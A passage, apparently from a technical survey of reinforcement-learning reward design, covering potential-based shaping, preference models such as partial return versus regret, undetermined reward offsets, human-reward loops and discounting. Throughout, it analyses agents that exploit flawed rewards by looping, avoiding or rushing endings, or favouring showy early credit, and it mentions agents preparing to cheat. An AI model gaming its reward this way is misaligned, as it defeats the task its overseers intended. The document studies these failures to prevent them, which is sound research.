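Setting the potential to zero at every ending can add reward for a failure. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives the example of an agent that has to get coffee without breaking a decoration, using negative potentials. Once the agent has the coffee, breaking a decoration ends the episode and adds a shaping reward of 1.0, because the potential rises from −1 to 0. Waiting adds 0.1 per step, which also totals 1.0 over an infinite wait when discounted at γ = 0.9. Because the added rewards are equal, only the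 task's own reward distinguishes success from failure. The designer can't fix this by giving bad endings a lower potential, since that would void the guarantee.

Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode because they push the agent more persistently towards the goal. This speeds up learning, but the best policy may change. To recover the original optimum, the method trains a second agent on the same experience, which doubles the computation, according to Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

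The right potential at a time limit depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If it is, the episode truly ends there and the potential should be zero. If the limit only interrupts training, many algorithms add an estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards. Under shaping, the correct estimate is V(s) − Φ(s), which cancels the leftover Φ(s), so the designer should not set the potential to zero.

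Without such an estimate, a long enough limit makes the leftover harmless. Canonaco and colleagues prove that the best policy survives if the limit H satisfies

H > log_γ [gap / (Φ_max + r_max/(1 − γ))]

where the gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best policies, r_max is the largest step reward, and potentials lie between 0 and Φ_max. For γ = 0.99, Φ_max = r_max = 1 and a gap of 1, this comes to 460 steps. A gap of 0.1 requires 689. In tasks with a single goal, they also prove that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that reach the goal within the limit.

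### Potentials that change during training

A potential may improve as the agent learns. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee can survive this if the added reward is

F = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

where Φ_k is the potential in use at step k. The version that scores a state when the agent arrives must also score it when the agent leaves, or the terms don't cancel.

Programs can easily break this rule. Many agents store old steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma warns that the terms no longer cancel if the program updates a stored step's arrival term but not its departure term. Updating both to the latest potential restores the static formula, but each new potential then changes the learner's target, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that learning will settle. When the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, any guarantee applies to a larger process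 that includes those estimates, and it doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

Hounwanou and colleagues' algorithm has this kind of mismatch when the agent moves from one subgoal to the next. Suppose the agent picks up a key and reaches a state that scores 1 for "pick up the key" and 0.2 for the next subgoal, "open the door". The algorithm scores the arrival against the old subgoal and adds γ × 1, but on the next step it scores the same state against the new subgoal and subtracts only 0.2. After discounting, the agent keeps 0.8γ as a reward for finishing a subgoal. Their proof treats the subgoal as part of the state, so the arrival term should have used the new subgoal.

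### Converting other bonuses

Many useful bonuses are not differences of potentials. Exploration bonuses, for example, reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so the agent may keep exploring instead of finishing the task. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward function into a potential-based form while keeping the guarantee. But Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the best policy.

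Forbes, Gupta and colleagues do the conversion by letting the agent collect the bonus as usual, then subtracting the total, adjusted for discounting, at the last step. This works for bonuses that don't depend on the agent's future actions. The large final penalty can teach the agent that late states are bad, so a normalised version subtracts the average bonus at every step, which keeps the expected final penalty near zero.

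They tested both versions in a grid where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. With the strongest bonus, the normalised version converged after 1.26 million steps and needed 51 steps per episode, while the unconverted bonus converged after 6.07 million and needed 62. The agent didn't learn the task without a bonus, or with the converted bonus when it wasn't normalised. With a weak bonus, the unconverted version converged slightly sooner, after 1.46 million steps compared with 1.67 million for the normalised one.

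The amount to be taken back becomes unmanageable in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, cancelling one point that the agent earned 1,000 steps earlier requires a penalty of about 23,000 points. Forbes, Wang and colleagues tried the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and rare rewards, and the agent never scored. They also tried fading the bonus out over the first half of training. That agent did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero.

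Their own method changes the bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look better or a better one look worse. All its variants scored higher than the unconverted bonus, and the best variant's improvement was statistically significant. The proof assumes exact value functions, but the program has only learned estimates of them.

### The ideal potential

Suppose the potential is V*, the optimal value function. The expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is then

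E[r + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

because r + γV*(s′) averages to Q*(s, a). The reward has become the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward therefore acts optimally, even if it ignores the future completely. In the first section's example, the careful opening would earn 0 and the showy one −2, long before the judge sees either report. If the environment is random, this holds only on average, so a good action can still be followed by a bad number.

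Anyone who knows V* has already solved the task, so Ng, Harada and Russell suggested approximating it. In one of their grid tasks, each step cost 1 point and a move succeeded 80% of the time, so they estimated the value of a state as minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Canonaco and colleagues solve a simplified task instead. For a building with eight rooms, they treat each room as one state, compute the optimal values on that coarse map and use them as the potential.

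### Shaping as a starting guess

Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action and adjusts it after every step in proportion to the error

r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates. The first learner's error includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as part of the reward. The second learner's error includes the same terms because its estimates for s′ and s are higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s). Given the same experience, both learners make the same updates, so their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s).

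That difference is the same for every action in a state, so the two learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates, as nearly all learners do. Wiewiora concludes that when the states fit in a table, one might as well set the starting values and skip the shaping.

The equivalence holds only if the potential is fixed and the starting value of each state can be set separately, which a neural network can't do. Shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, but the equivalence explains how it still helps, by supplying a first guess at each state's value. For methods that adjust the policy directly, Canonaco and colleagues show that shaping amounts to subtracting a baseline Φ(s), which can reduce noise but doesn't change the expected update.

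The Brown slides say that even a terrible potential does limited damage, because the best policy stays the same. But Wiewiora writes that if the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

Even the ideal potential can fail if it doesn't suit the learner's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used Φ = V* on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. Q-learning with starting estimates of 1 or −1 hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. At 1, every untried action looks better than the best action's true value of 0, so the agent has to try everything, often several times. At −1, a poor action with a true value of −0.1 looks better than untried actions, so the agent tends to repeat it. Starting at 0 worked, but performance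 took a long time to stabilise. The best starting value was very close to 0, and the paper gives it as 0.01, though its explanation better fits a value just below 0.

### The same optimum, different learning

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured such effects in 160 training runs. Their agent has 324 steps to cross a small grid from one corner to the opposite one. A wall or a line of lava with a single opening blocks the way, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7×7 or 5×5 cells. Every run lasted 3 million steps and used the same PPO settings with γ = 0.99, so only the added reward differed.

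Both potentials equal the negative of the remaining distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. The straight-line potential measures that distance without regard to obstacles, while the shortest-path potential measures it along the route through the opening. For comparison, an approach-only bonus, like the reward for the bicycle, adds reward when the straight-line potential increases and subtracts none when it decreases. Each row of the table covers ten runs. Early deaths are the share of episodes ending in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

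| Obstacle and view | Added reward | Average success over training | Runs that never learned | Early deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lava, 7×7 | None | 0.56 | 1 | 0.225 |
| Lava, 7×7 | Straight-line | 0.45 | 3 | 0.533 |
| Lava, 7×7 | Shortest-path | 0.84 | 0 | 0.289 |
| Lava, 7×7 | Approach-only | 0.00 | 10 | 0.077 |
| Lava, 5×5 | None | 0.44 | 2 | 0.187 |
| Lava, 5×5 | Straight-line | 0.45 | 1 | 0.582 |
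| Lava, 5×5 | Shortest-path | 0.79 | 0 | 0.430 |
| Wall, 7×7 | None | 0.89 | 0 | – |
| Wall, 7×7 | Straight-line | 0.90 | 0 | – |
| Wall, 7×7 | Shortest-path | 0.88 | 0 | – |
| Wall, 7×7 | Approach-only | 0.00 | 10 | – |
| Wall, 5×5 | None | 0.94 | 0 | – |
| Wall, 5×5 | Straight-line | 0.82 | 0 | – |
| Wall, 5×5 | Shortest-path | 0.65 | 3 | – |
| Wall, 5×5 | Shortest-path, shifted | 0.61 | 2 | – |

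None of the 20 runs with the approach-only bonus learned the task. Moving back and forth between two cells earns up to 0.118 every six actions. Repeated forever, this gives a discounted total of about 2, roughly as much as reaching the goal. The agents looped in almost every test episode. Because they hardly went anywhere, their low death rate is not evidence of safety.

The shortest-path potential helped with lava. Without shaping, the agent soon learned to avoid the lava but often failed to find the opening, and this potential led it there. The improvement over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential, which can point at an obstacle, had no detectable benefit with lava. With a wall and the smaller view, it made learning significantly slower than it was without shaping.

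The early deaths happen because every ending has a potential of zero. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava raises the straight-line potential from −0.5 to 0 and earns 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a complete episode, dying and reaching the goal bring the same discounted shaping total, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent that has just started training hasn't learned this yet.

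Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of cells next to lava, but it didn't help. Going by the formula, this is probably because a step into lava gets a shaping reward of −Φ(s), so lowering the potential beside the lava increases the reward for the fatal step.

The three failures with a wall and the smaller view are harder to explain. In those runs the agent looped until time ran out in almost every training episode. The potentials are negative, so an agent that stays put earns a positive shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ per step, which is 0.01 at the starting distance. In these runs the undiscounted return was 2.51 to 2.77 in episodes that ran out of time and only 2.11 to 2.14 in episodes that reached the goal, which made it look as if the agent had learned to wait.

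To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except at endings, so that the agent lost points by waiting. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the loops were about as common as before, so the reward for waiting can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the value network may have trouble learning V − Φ from a small view, since Φ depends on a map the agent can't see, or that the automatic rescaling of rewards may interfere, but they tested neither idea. There were also few failures, and the experiments covered only two small tasks and one set of PPO settings.

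### Constant shifts

Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-final state doesn't change which policies are best, but it changes almost every reward the agent receives. The shaping reward falls by c on the step that ends the episode and by (1 − γ)c on every other step. In the wall experiment, where the shortest route takes 12 moves, a shift of 1 reduced the shaping reward for the last step to about −0.92. The task's reward for reaching the goal is at most 1, so the total reward for that step was at most about 0.08.

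Müller and Kudenko use shifts to match the potential to the learner's starting values. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

Ideally, steps to a higher potential pass this test and other steps fail it. The shift that removes the influence of the usual step reward r and of Q₀ is

c = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀

They tested this on a grid where only the goal gave a reward, with starting values of −1, 0 and 1. Within 250,000 steps, the agent learned the best route only when the shift matched its starting value.

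In a version of the grid where each step lost the agent 1 point, agents trained with the matching shift either learned very quickly or not at all. With γ = 0.95 and starting values of 0, the formula gives c = −20, which adds 20 points to any step that ends an episode. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero at the time limit, so running out of time earned the 20 points too, and some agents kept returning to the place where they had run out of time. This problem did not occur in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and the shift that offset the step penalty there gave the most reliable learning and the best policies.

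No constant shift removes another difficulty, which matters for progress scores. When the potential is positive, a step that raises it by δ earns a positive shaping reward only if

δ > Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

At γ = 0.99, a robot at 90% progress has to gain 0.9 percentage points in a single step to avoid a penalty. A robot that works steadily through a 500-step task gains only 0.2 points per step, so it receives a negative shaping reward at every step after about 20% progress. Shifting the potential below zero causes the opposite error, rewarding small steps backwards. Müller and Kudenko propose a potential that grows exponentially with progress, which makes the threshold the same at every stage. With their base of 32, the threshold is about 0.29 percentage points per step, which is still too high for this robot, but a base of 200 would lower it to below 0.2.

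## Preference comparisons and the value of stopping

A person who can't score a robot's progress can often still watch two short clips and pick the better one. In reward learning from comparisons, an algorithm fits step rewards that explain these choices. The comparisons usually determine which of two actions is better, but they can fail to determine whether an extra step is worth taking at all. An agent trained on the learned rewards may then avoid finishing its task or quit too early. How serious this problem is depends partly on what people have in mind when they compare clips.

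### Two models of what people compare

A *segment* is a stretch of an episode, often only a few steps long. The usual method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, shows people pairs of segments and searches for the step reward that makes their choices most likely. It relies on the standard Bradley–Terry model from the first section, here in a shorter form:

P(segment 1 preferred) = σ(sum of rewards in segment 1 − sum of rewards in segment 2)

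where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The sum of the rewards within a segment is its *partial return*.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) objects that partial return ignores where a segment starts and ends. In one of its examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the car hits it. The other clip shows a car that was about to crash escaping with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a clip, so the car heading for the wall has the higher partial return. Most people would surely prefer the escape.

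Their alternative is *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best available behaviour. For one step, regret is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. For a segment, it is the sum over the steps. If nothing in the environment is random, the values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

regret = V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(last state)]

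The probability that people prefer segment 1 is then σ(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1).

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) compares the two models on a grid where the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. Suppose one segment has two steps towards the goal and the other has two steps away from it. Both partial returns are −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. But the steps towards the goal are the best available, so their regret is 0. Each step away loses a point and adds a step that will lose another, so that segment has a regret of 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people choose the steps towards the goal 98% of the time.

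The models also differ in how they treat lucky outcomes. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, but it also has positive regret because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

The regret and partial return models agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, and nothing is random. The difference in regret then equals the difference in partial return. The models therefore differ mostly on segments from the middle of an episode rather than on complete episodes.

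### An advantage in place of a reward

Suppose people judge segments by regret, but the training method assumes they use partial return. Both formulas add up a function g(s, a) over the steps of each segment and compare the totals. The method finds the g that best explains the choices and treats it as a reward, but because the choices came from regret, that g is the optimal advantage A*.

Knox and colleagues show that this mistake is harmless if the largest value of g in every state is exactly zero. The proof takes three steps:

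- No step reward is above zero, so no policy can have a return above zero.
- Every state offers an action with a reward of zero, so an agent that always takes such actions has a return of exactly zero. The optimal value of every state is therefore zero.
- The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which is g(s, a) + γ · 0 = g(s, a). The best action is the one with the highest g.

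The exact optimal advantage meets this condition by definition, so using it as the reward gives the same optimal policies as the true reward, whatever the discount factor. It should also be easy to learn from, because it is the true reward shaped with the ideal potential V*. Knox and colleagues tested this by running Q-learning on 100 gridworlds. Q-learning learned faster from a function fitted to 100,000 comparisons than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantage.

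Training an agent on g is not strictly necessary, because the agent could take the action with the highest g in each state. The usual preference training of chat models is equivalent to this, since it compares single responses and sets γ = 0.

### The offset that comparisons leave open

A fitted function only approximates the advantage, and the data can't reveal one kind of error, a constant c added to the reward for every step. This constant adds c × n to the total for a segment of n steps. If both segments in a comparison have n steps, the difference between their totals stays the same, so every value of c explains the comparisons equally well.

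If every episode has the same length, c doesn't affect which policy is best. But when the agent can influence the length, c acts as a reward or penalty for each extra step. In the grid where every step has a reward of -1, setting c to 2 changes that reward to +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever.

The same thing can happen to an advantage. Suppose an agent is three steps from its goal and each step gives a reward of −1. At the start it can also quit, which takes one step and gives a reward of −4. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, a step back has −2, and quitting has −1. The table shows the undiscounted totals when a training method uses these advantages as rewards, with three offsets.

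| Behaviour | Steps | No offset | Offset +1.5 | Offset −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight to the goal | 3 | 0 | 4.5 | −3 |
| Quit at the start | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Step back and forth 50 times, never finish | 100 | −100 | 50 | −200 |

With an offset of +1.5, the agent gains a point each time it steps back and forth, so it never finishes, while an offset of −1 makes it quit. Offsets between −0.5 and 1 do no harm in this example. The failures happen because the agent adds up scores over time. An agent that just takes the highest-scoring action in each state would go to the goal in all three cases, because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the actions.

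Explicitly fitting the regret model avoids the problem. Adding a constant to the true reward can change which actions are best, which changes the regrets and so the predicted choices. Knox and colleagues (2022) prove that unlimited comparisons made by regret always identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward. They give three reasons why comparisons made by partial return may fail to do so, one of which is that the constant offset can be left undetermined.

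The regret model is harder to fit, though, because calculating regret requires the optimal values under every reward considered during fitting. Knox and colleagues approximate these values from a set of policies prepared in advance, which is slower, and their fitting error fluctuated so much that they kept the best result from the whole run instead of the last one. The regret model also handles mismatched data less well, since fitting it to choices generated from partial return worked worse than fitting the partial return model to choices generated from regret.

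### Testing the effect of loops

In practice, the errors in a fitted function differ from state to state, so no single offset describes them. Knox and colleagues instead look at *loops*, sequences of behaviour that start and end in the same state. If the best loop has a positive total reward, an agent that doesn't discount can repeat it for unlimited reward and will never finish. If every loop has a negative total, continuing forever would accumulate unlimited negative reward, so the agent will end the episode in whatever way it can.

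To test this, they built 90 gridworlds of three to ten cells. In 60 of them the best policy ended the episode, and in the other 30 it continued forever. A program compared segments of one or two steps by regret, with or without random errors, and supplied 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons per run, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run, one agent used the fitted function as a reward, and another took the action it scored highest in each state.

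The two agents performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent did better. In the remaining two, both agents were close to optimal and differed by less than 0.1 on a scale where the optimum is 1. A bias towards stopping or continuing sometimes helped, because it happened to suit the task and made up for other errors in the fitted function.

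This is strong evidence for the explanation. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem occurs, because the grids were tiny and the judge was a program that followed the regret model. The explanation is also hard to use in advance. Knox and colleagues haven't worked out what makes the best loop positive or negative, and they warn designers not to rely on it.

### Adding steps after the end

The remedy is to treat a finished episode as continuing in an end state where every step has zero reward. The comparisons then include segments that finish early and spend their remaining steps in that state.

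In one three-step segment, the agent takes the last step to the goal and then spends two steps in the end state. In another, it takes three steps towards the goal and spends none in the end state. Both segments have zero regret, so a judge who goes by regret has no preference between them. An offset of c adds c to the first segment's total reward and 3c to the second's. The totals are equal only if c = 0, so this comparison is enough to identify the offset.

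Knox and colleagues tested the remedy in 30 gridworlds. It moved the largest score in each state closer to zero, though not all the way, and the effect grew with the number of comparisons. Agents that used the fitted function as a reward did poorly without the added steps, while agents that acted on the scores directly were hardly affected.

The effect was large with human judges. On a delivery task, Knox and colleagues scored policies on a scale where 0 was as good as acting at random and 1 was optimal. When they left out segments that ended early, the reward they fitted under the partial-return model produced a policy that scored −12.7, while the reward they fitted to the same choices under the regret model produced one that scored 0.999. When they included those segments, both models gave near-optimal policies on the full dataset. The score of −12.7 probably means that the agent avoided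 every ending and kept incurring a penalty at each step.

Longer segments may help too. In tests with 30 gridworlds, the partial-return model did better as segments grew from 1 to 20 steps. One likely reason is that a longer segment is more likely to reach an ending.

The remedy also assumes that people place no value on the time after a task ends, which the comparisons don't establish. Someone who knows that a delivery robot can start another paid job when it finishes may value that time. The rewards fitted to the individual steps would then wrongly include that person's preference for finishing early.

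Other methods set the offset implicitly, by rescaling the reward to a standard average, squeezing it into a fixed range, or penalising large values. Knox and colleagues point out that papers using these methods don't discuss the resulting assumptions about the value of continuing. Making all episodes the same length, as Brown and colleagues did in Cliff Walking, removes the effect of a constant offset, but the designer still has to decide what reward the agent gets between finishing the task and the end of the episode.

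Another option is to subtract the largest score in each state from all the scores in that state, so the maximum becomes zero. In the 90 small gridworlds, this removed every difference between the two agents. But Knox and colleagues advise against it, because it can ruin a reward if people did judge by partial return. In the grid where every step loses 1 point, the subtraction would make every reward zero, and the agent would have no reason to reach the goal.

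### How people compare segments

In the 2022 study, Knox and colleagues also tested which model describes people better. Participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, while each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road. Coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

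They measured how well each model predicted choices it hadn't been fitted to. A lower loss is better, and the last column converts the loss into a rough average probability that the model gave to people's actual choices.

| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Freely weighted mixture | 0.548 | 58% |

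The mixture gives separate weights to the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. The weights are 0, 1 and 0 for pure partial return, and −1, 1 and 1 for pure regret. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way, but they adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as they would under pure regret.

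So regret describes people's preferences better than partial return does, but not completely, and even the best of these models predicts individual choices weakly. The participants also knew the exact reward for every event, unlike a person judging a real robot or a written report. But the designers had deliberately chosen a task where bad moves are easy to spot and the best move often isn't, which works against regret because it assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour.

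### Teaching people to judge differently

If people don't fit the model, one option is to change how they judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this on similar delivery tasks. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

They first displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. People's choices moved significantly towards whichever model the number came from. This works only as a demonstration, since calculating those numbers requires already knowing the reward.

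Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues next taught groups of ten people to calculate either partial return or regret and practise using it. Both groups' choices moved significantly towards the model they had learned. When the researchers repeated the lesson and then gave people an unfamiliar spaceship task, those trained on partial return still followed that model, but regret training had no measurable effect on choices. The researchers suspect fatigue, as the regret group reported more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because people with no special training already fitted the regret model better than the partial-return group fitted the partial-return model.

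The easiest method was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the task with random teleports, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider expected outcomes, including luck, but it moved them significantly towards regret. With nine or ten people per group, these differences are hard to interpret, but they suggest that the wording of a question can affect the learned reward.

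Choices that fit a preference model better didn't always produce a better reward. In the original delivery task, people trained to judge by partial return made choices that fit the partial-return model much better than untrained people's choices did, but the rewards learned from them led to good policies less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial-return model's identifiability problems, meaning that very different rewards can explain the same choices, however closely people follow the model.

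### The peak-end rule

Both formulas sum a quantity over the steps of a segment, but research on how people remember experiences suggests that people often don't judge them by summing. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly warmer but stayed unpleasant. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

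The *peak-end rule* explains this with the idea that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and falls to 5 by the end of the longer trial. The average of peak and end is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one, so the long one seems better, although summing the pain over time would favour the short one.

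If people judge an agent's behaviour in this way, early endings become a less reliable remedy. They reveal the offset only if the judge notices and cares that one segment took more working steps than another. If the judge ignores duration, extra steps would appear to carry no penalty. It isn't clear how far this applies, because the volunteers were judging their own pain, not clips of a van. The delivery study found that the end of a segment matters a great deal, but it measured what the van could still earn from there, not how pleasant the last moment was, and it didn't test for a peak effect.

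### Loops under mostly positive feedback

Loops can also arise when people give rewards directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied trainers who watch an agent and press one key to reward it and another to punish it. Across two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the trainers who taught agents to play Tetris gave mostly reward even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

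A trainer who approves of each sensible move gives something like an advantage with a positive offset. If a circular route earns more approval than disapproval on each lap, the agent has the same reason to keep circling as the bicycle in the previous section. Without discounting, no finite bonus at the goal can outweigh the reward from circling forever. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem.

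Knox and Stone took reward models learned from 19 trainers on Mountain Car and trained a new agent on each one without discounting. All 19 agents performed as badly as possible, running out of time in every episode. The five that Knox and Stone watched all went round in circles. Yet for every trainer, the undiscounted agent collected more predicted approval per episode than an agent that considered only immediate reward.

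Those trainers had taught an agent that cared only about immediate reward, which may have encouraged them to praise each move. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people taught agents that looked ahead to different degrees, so that trainers could adapt to their agent. The task was a small maze of 30 cells. Thirty-five of the reward models still contained a loop with a positive total. Half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment also created one. The seven models without such a loop all came from trainers who gave less than 0.63 points of reward for every point of punishment. Avoiding the problem by being stricter would therefore take more punishment than most people naturally give.

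Adding steps with zero reward after the end doesn't help, because the two keys already fix the zero point and zero is still worse than a loop that earns approval. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) instead made the task continuous, so that the agent returns to the start after reaching the goal. Suppose a loop earns an average of 0.5 points per step and the route to the goal earns an average of 0.7 per step. Looping forever earns more in total if the episode ends at the goal, because the loop keeps adding reward, but the route earns more if the agent can repeat it indefinitely.

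In simple tasks, the change reduced the problem and sometimes removed it. Agents that looked far ahead could then learn successfully from human reward. The change worked less well when the agent mainly updated its value estimates for states near its current position, as it might have to in a large environment. Mostly positive feedback then caused trouble again, even though the task never ended.

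## Discounting, short horizons and front-loaded credit

Return decomposition and potential-based shaping leave the best policy unchanged only under certain conditions, some of which concern the learner. A learner that discounts future rewards, or counts only the next few, gives extra weight to early credit, so it can prefer work that looks good early to work that turns out better. Some researchers still shorten the horizon on purpose, because an agent that ignores future rewards has no incentive to prepare ways to get them by cheating.

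### When early credit beats a better verdict

In the opening section's example, the showy report earned 8 points at step 1 and the careful one earned 10 at step 3, so the showy report won at any γ below about 0.89. Now suppose that the careful report's quality becomes visible only in the finished text, at step 4. Its credit arrives three steps after the showy report's, and the showy report wins whenever

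8 > 10γ³, which means γ < 0.928

At γ = 0.9, the careful report's 10 points are worth only 7.29 at the start, even though the judge preferred it. Raising γ helps only if the delay is short. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the showy report still wins if its credit arrives at least 23 steps earlier.

Shrinking early credit fixes the problem. Since the verdict arrives at the end, a method that gives credit k steps before the end should multiply it by γ^k. The showy report's 8 points become 8 × 0.9³ = 5.83, and the careful report wins with 7.29. The discounted sum of every episode then equals the discounted verdict, so the proof from return decomposition applies again, with discounted sums in place of plain ones. DreamSmooth applied the same rule in the other direction by enlarging late credit.

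The correction depends on how many steps remain. A program that assigns credit after the episode ends can count them, but a learned reward that scores each step as it happens has to estimate the number.

The correction also restores only the ranking by discounted reward, which can differ from the judge's ranking. Suppose the showy report takes two steps, the careful one takes five, and each earns its whole reward at the end. At γ = 0.9, the showy report is worth 7.2 and the careful one 6.56, so the showy report ranks higher even though nobody has moved any credit. If the time taken shouldn't count, the learner needs a γ of 1 or very close to it, which usually makes its estimates noisier.

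Sun and Ding (2026), in *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service*, build discounting into the redistribution. Their program schedules requests to language models in a data centre so that the centre's power use follows a target from the electricity grid. It makes decisions every few milliseconds, but the target changes only every two to four seconds, and the reward for matching it arrives at the end of each interval. Sun and Ding train a network to assign this reward to individual decisions, using the discounted reward of each stretch of steps instead of the plain sum. They prove that the new problem is approximately equivalent to the original. If an interval contained 200 decisions and γ were 0.99, moving the final reward to the first decision without adjusting for discounting would make it count more than seven times as much.

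### Paying for plain changes in a score

A similar error is easy to make with progress scores. The shaping formula pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but it seems natural to leave out the γ and pay the plain change in the score. The difference between the two is

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed part is the shaping term, which doesn't change the best policy. The rest is a bonus at every step for being in a high-scoring state, so it rewards the agent for reaching such states early and staying there.

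A plain change of zero for standing still amounts to a bonus for staying because correct shaping would penalize the robot for standing still. At a score of 0.9, the discounted penalties over an endless wait add up to 0.9, which cancels all the credit for reaching that score. Plain changes carry no such penalty, so the robot keeps the credit.

Suppose this robot is one step from finishing, which earns a task reward of B. The potential is zero after the end, as the shaping theorem requires. From this point on, the discounted totals are:

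| Reward | Finish now | Wait forever | Advantage of finishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | B | 0 | B |
| With shaping | B − 0.9 | −0.9 | B |
| With plain changes | B − 0.9 | 0 | B − 0.9 |

The robot rewarded for plain changes never finishes when B = 0.5 and finishes when B = 1, but the incentive is then only a tenth of what it was.

Giving the finished state a score of 1 instead of zero removes this trap, because finishing then raises the score. The preference for early gains remains. In the report example, plain changes in visible quality give the showy report 8 points at step 1, the same front-loaded credit as before.

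Negative scores reverse the error. If the score is minus the distance to the goal, leaving out γ acts as a small penalty for every step spent far from the goal. This can encourage the agent to hurry, but it also makes any quick ending, even a bad one, more attractive.

In RUDDER, using plain changes in predicted return as rewards is safe if the predictions are exact for the current policy, because later rewards then average zero and discounting them makes no difference. An exact prediction would jump to 10 as soon as the agent opened carefully, or to 8 as soon as it opened with charts. Discounting introduces bias when the prediction lags behind merit, as visible quality does.

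### Counting only the next h steps

Some learners ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps, h. Under shaping, the return that such a learner counts from state s_t is

r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(h−1)r_{t+h−1} + γ^h Φ(s_{t+h}) − Φ(s_t)

These are the real rewards within the horizon, plus the discounted score of the state where the horizon ends, minus the score of the current state. As in the shaping proof, the scores in between cancel, and the current state's score is the same whatever the agent does. But the score at the horizon affects the choice, because it stands in for everything that happens afterwards.

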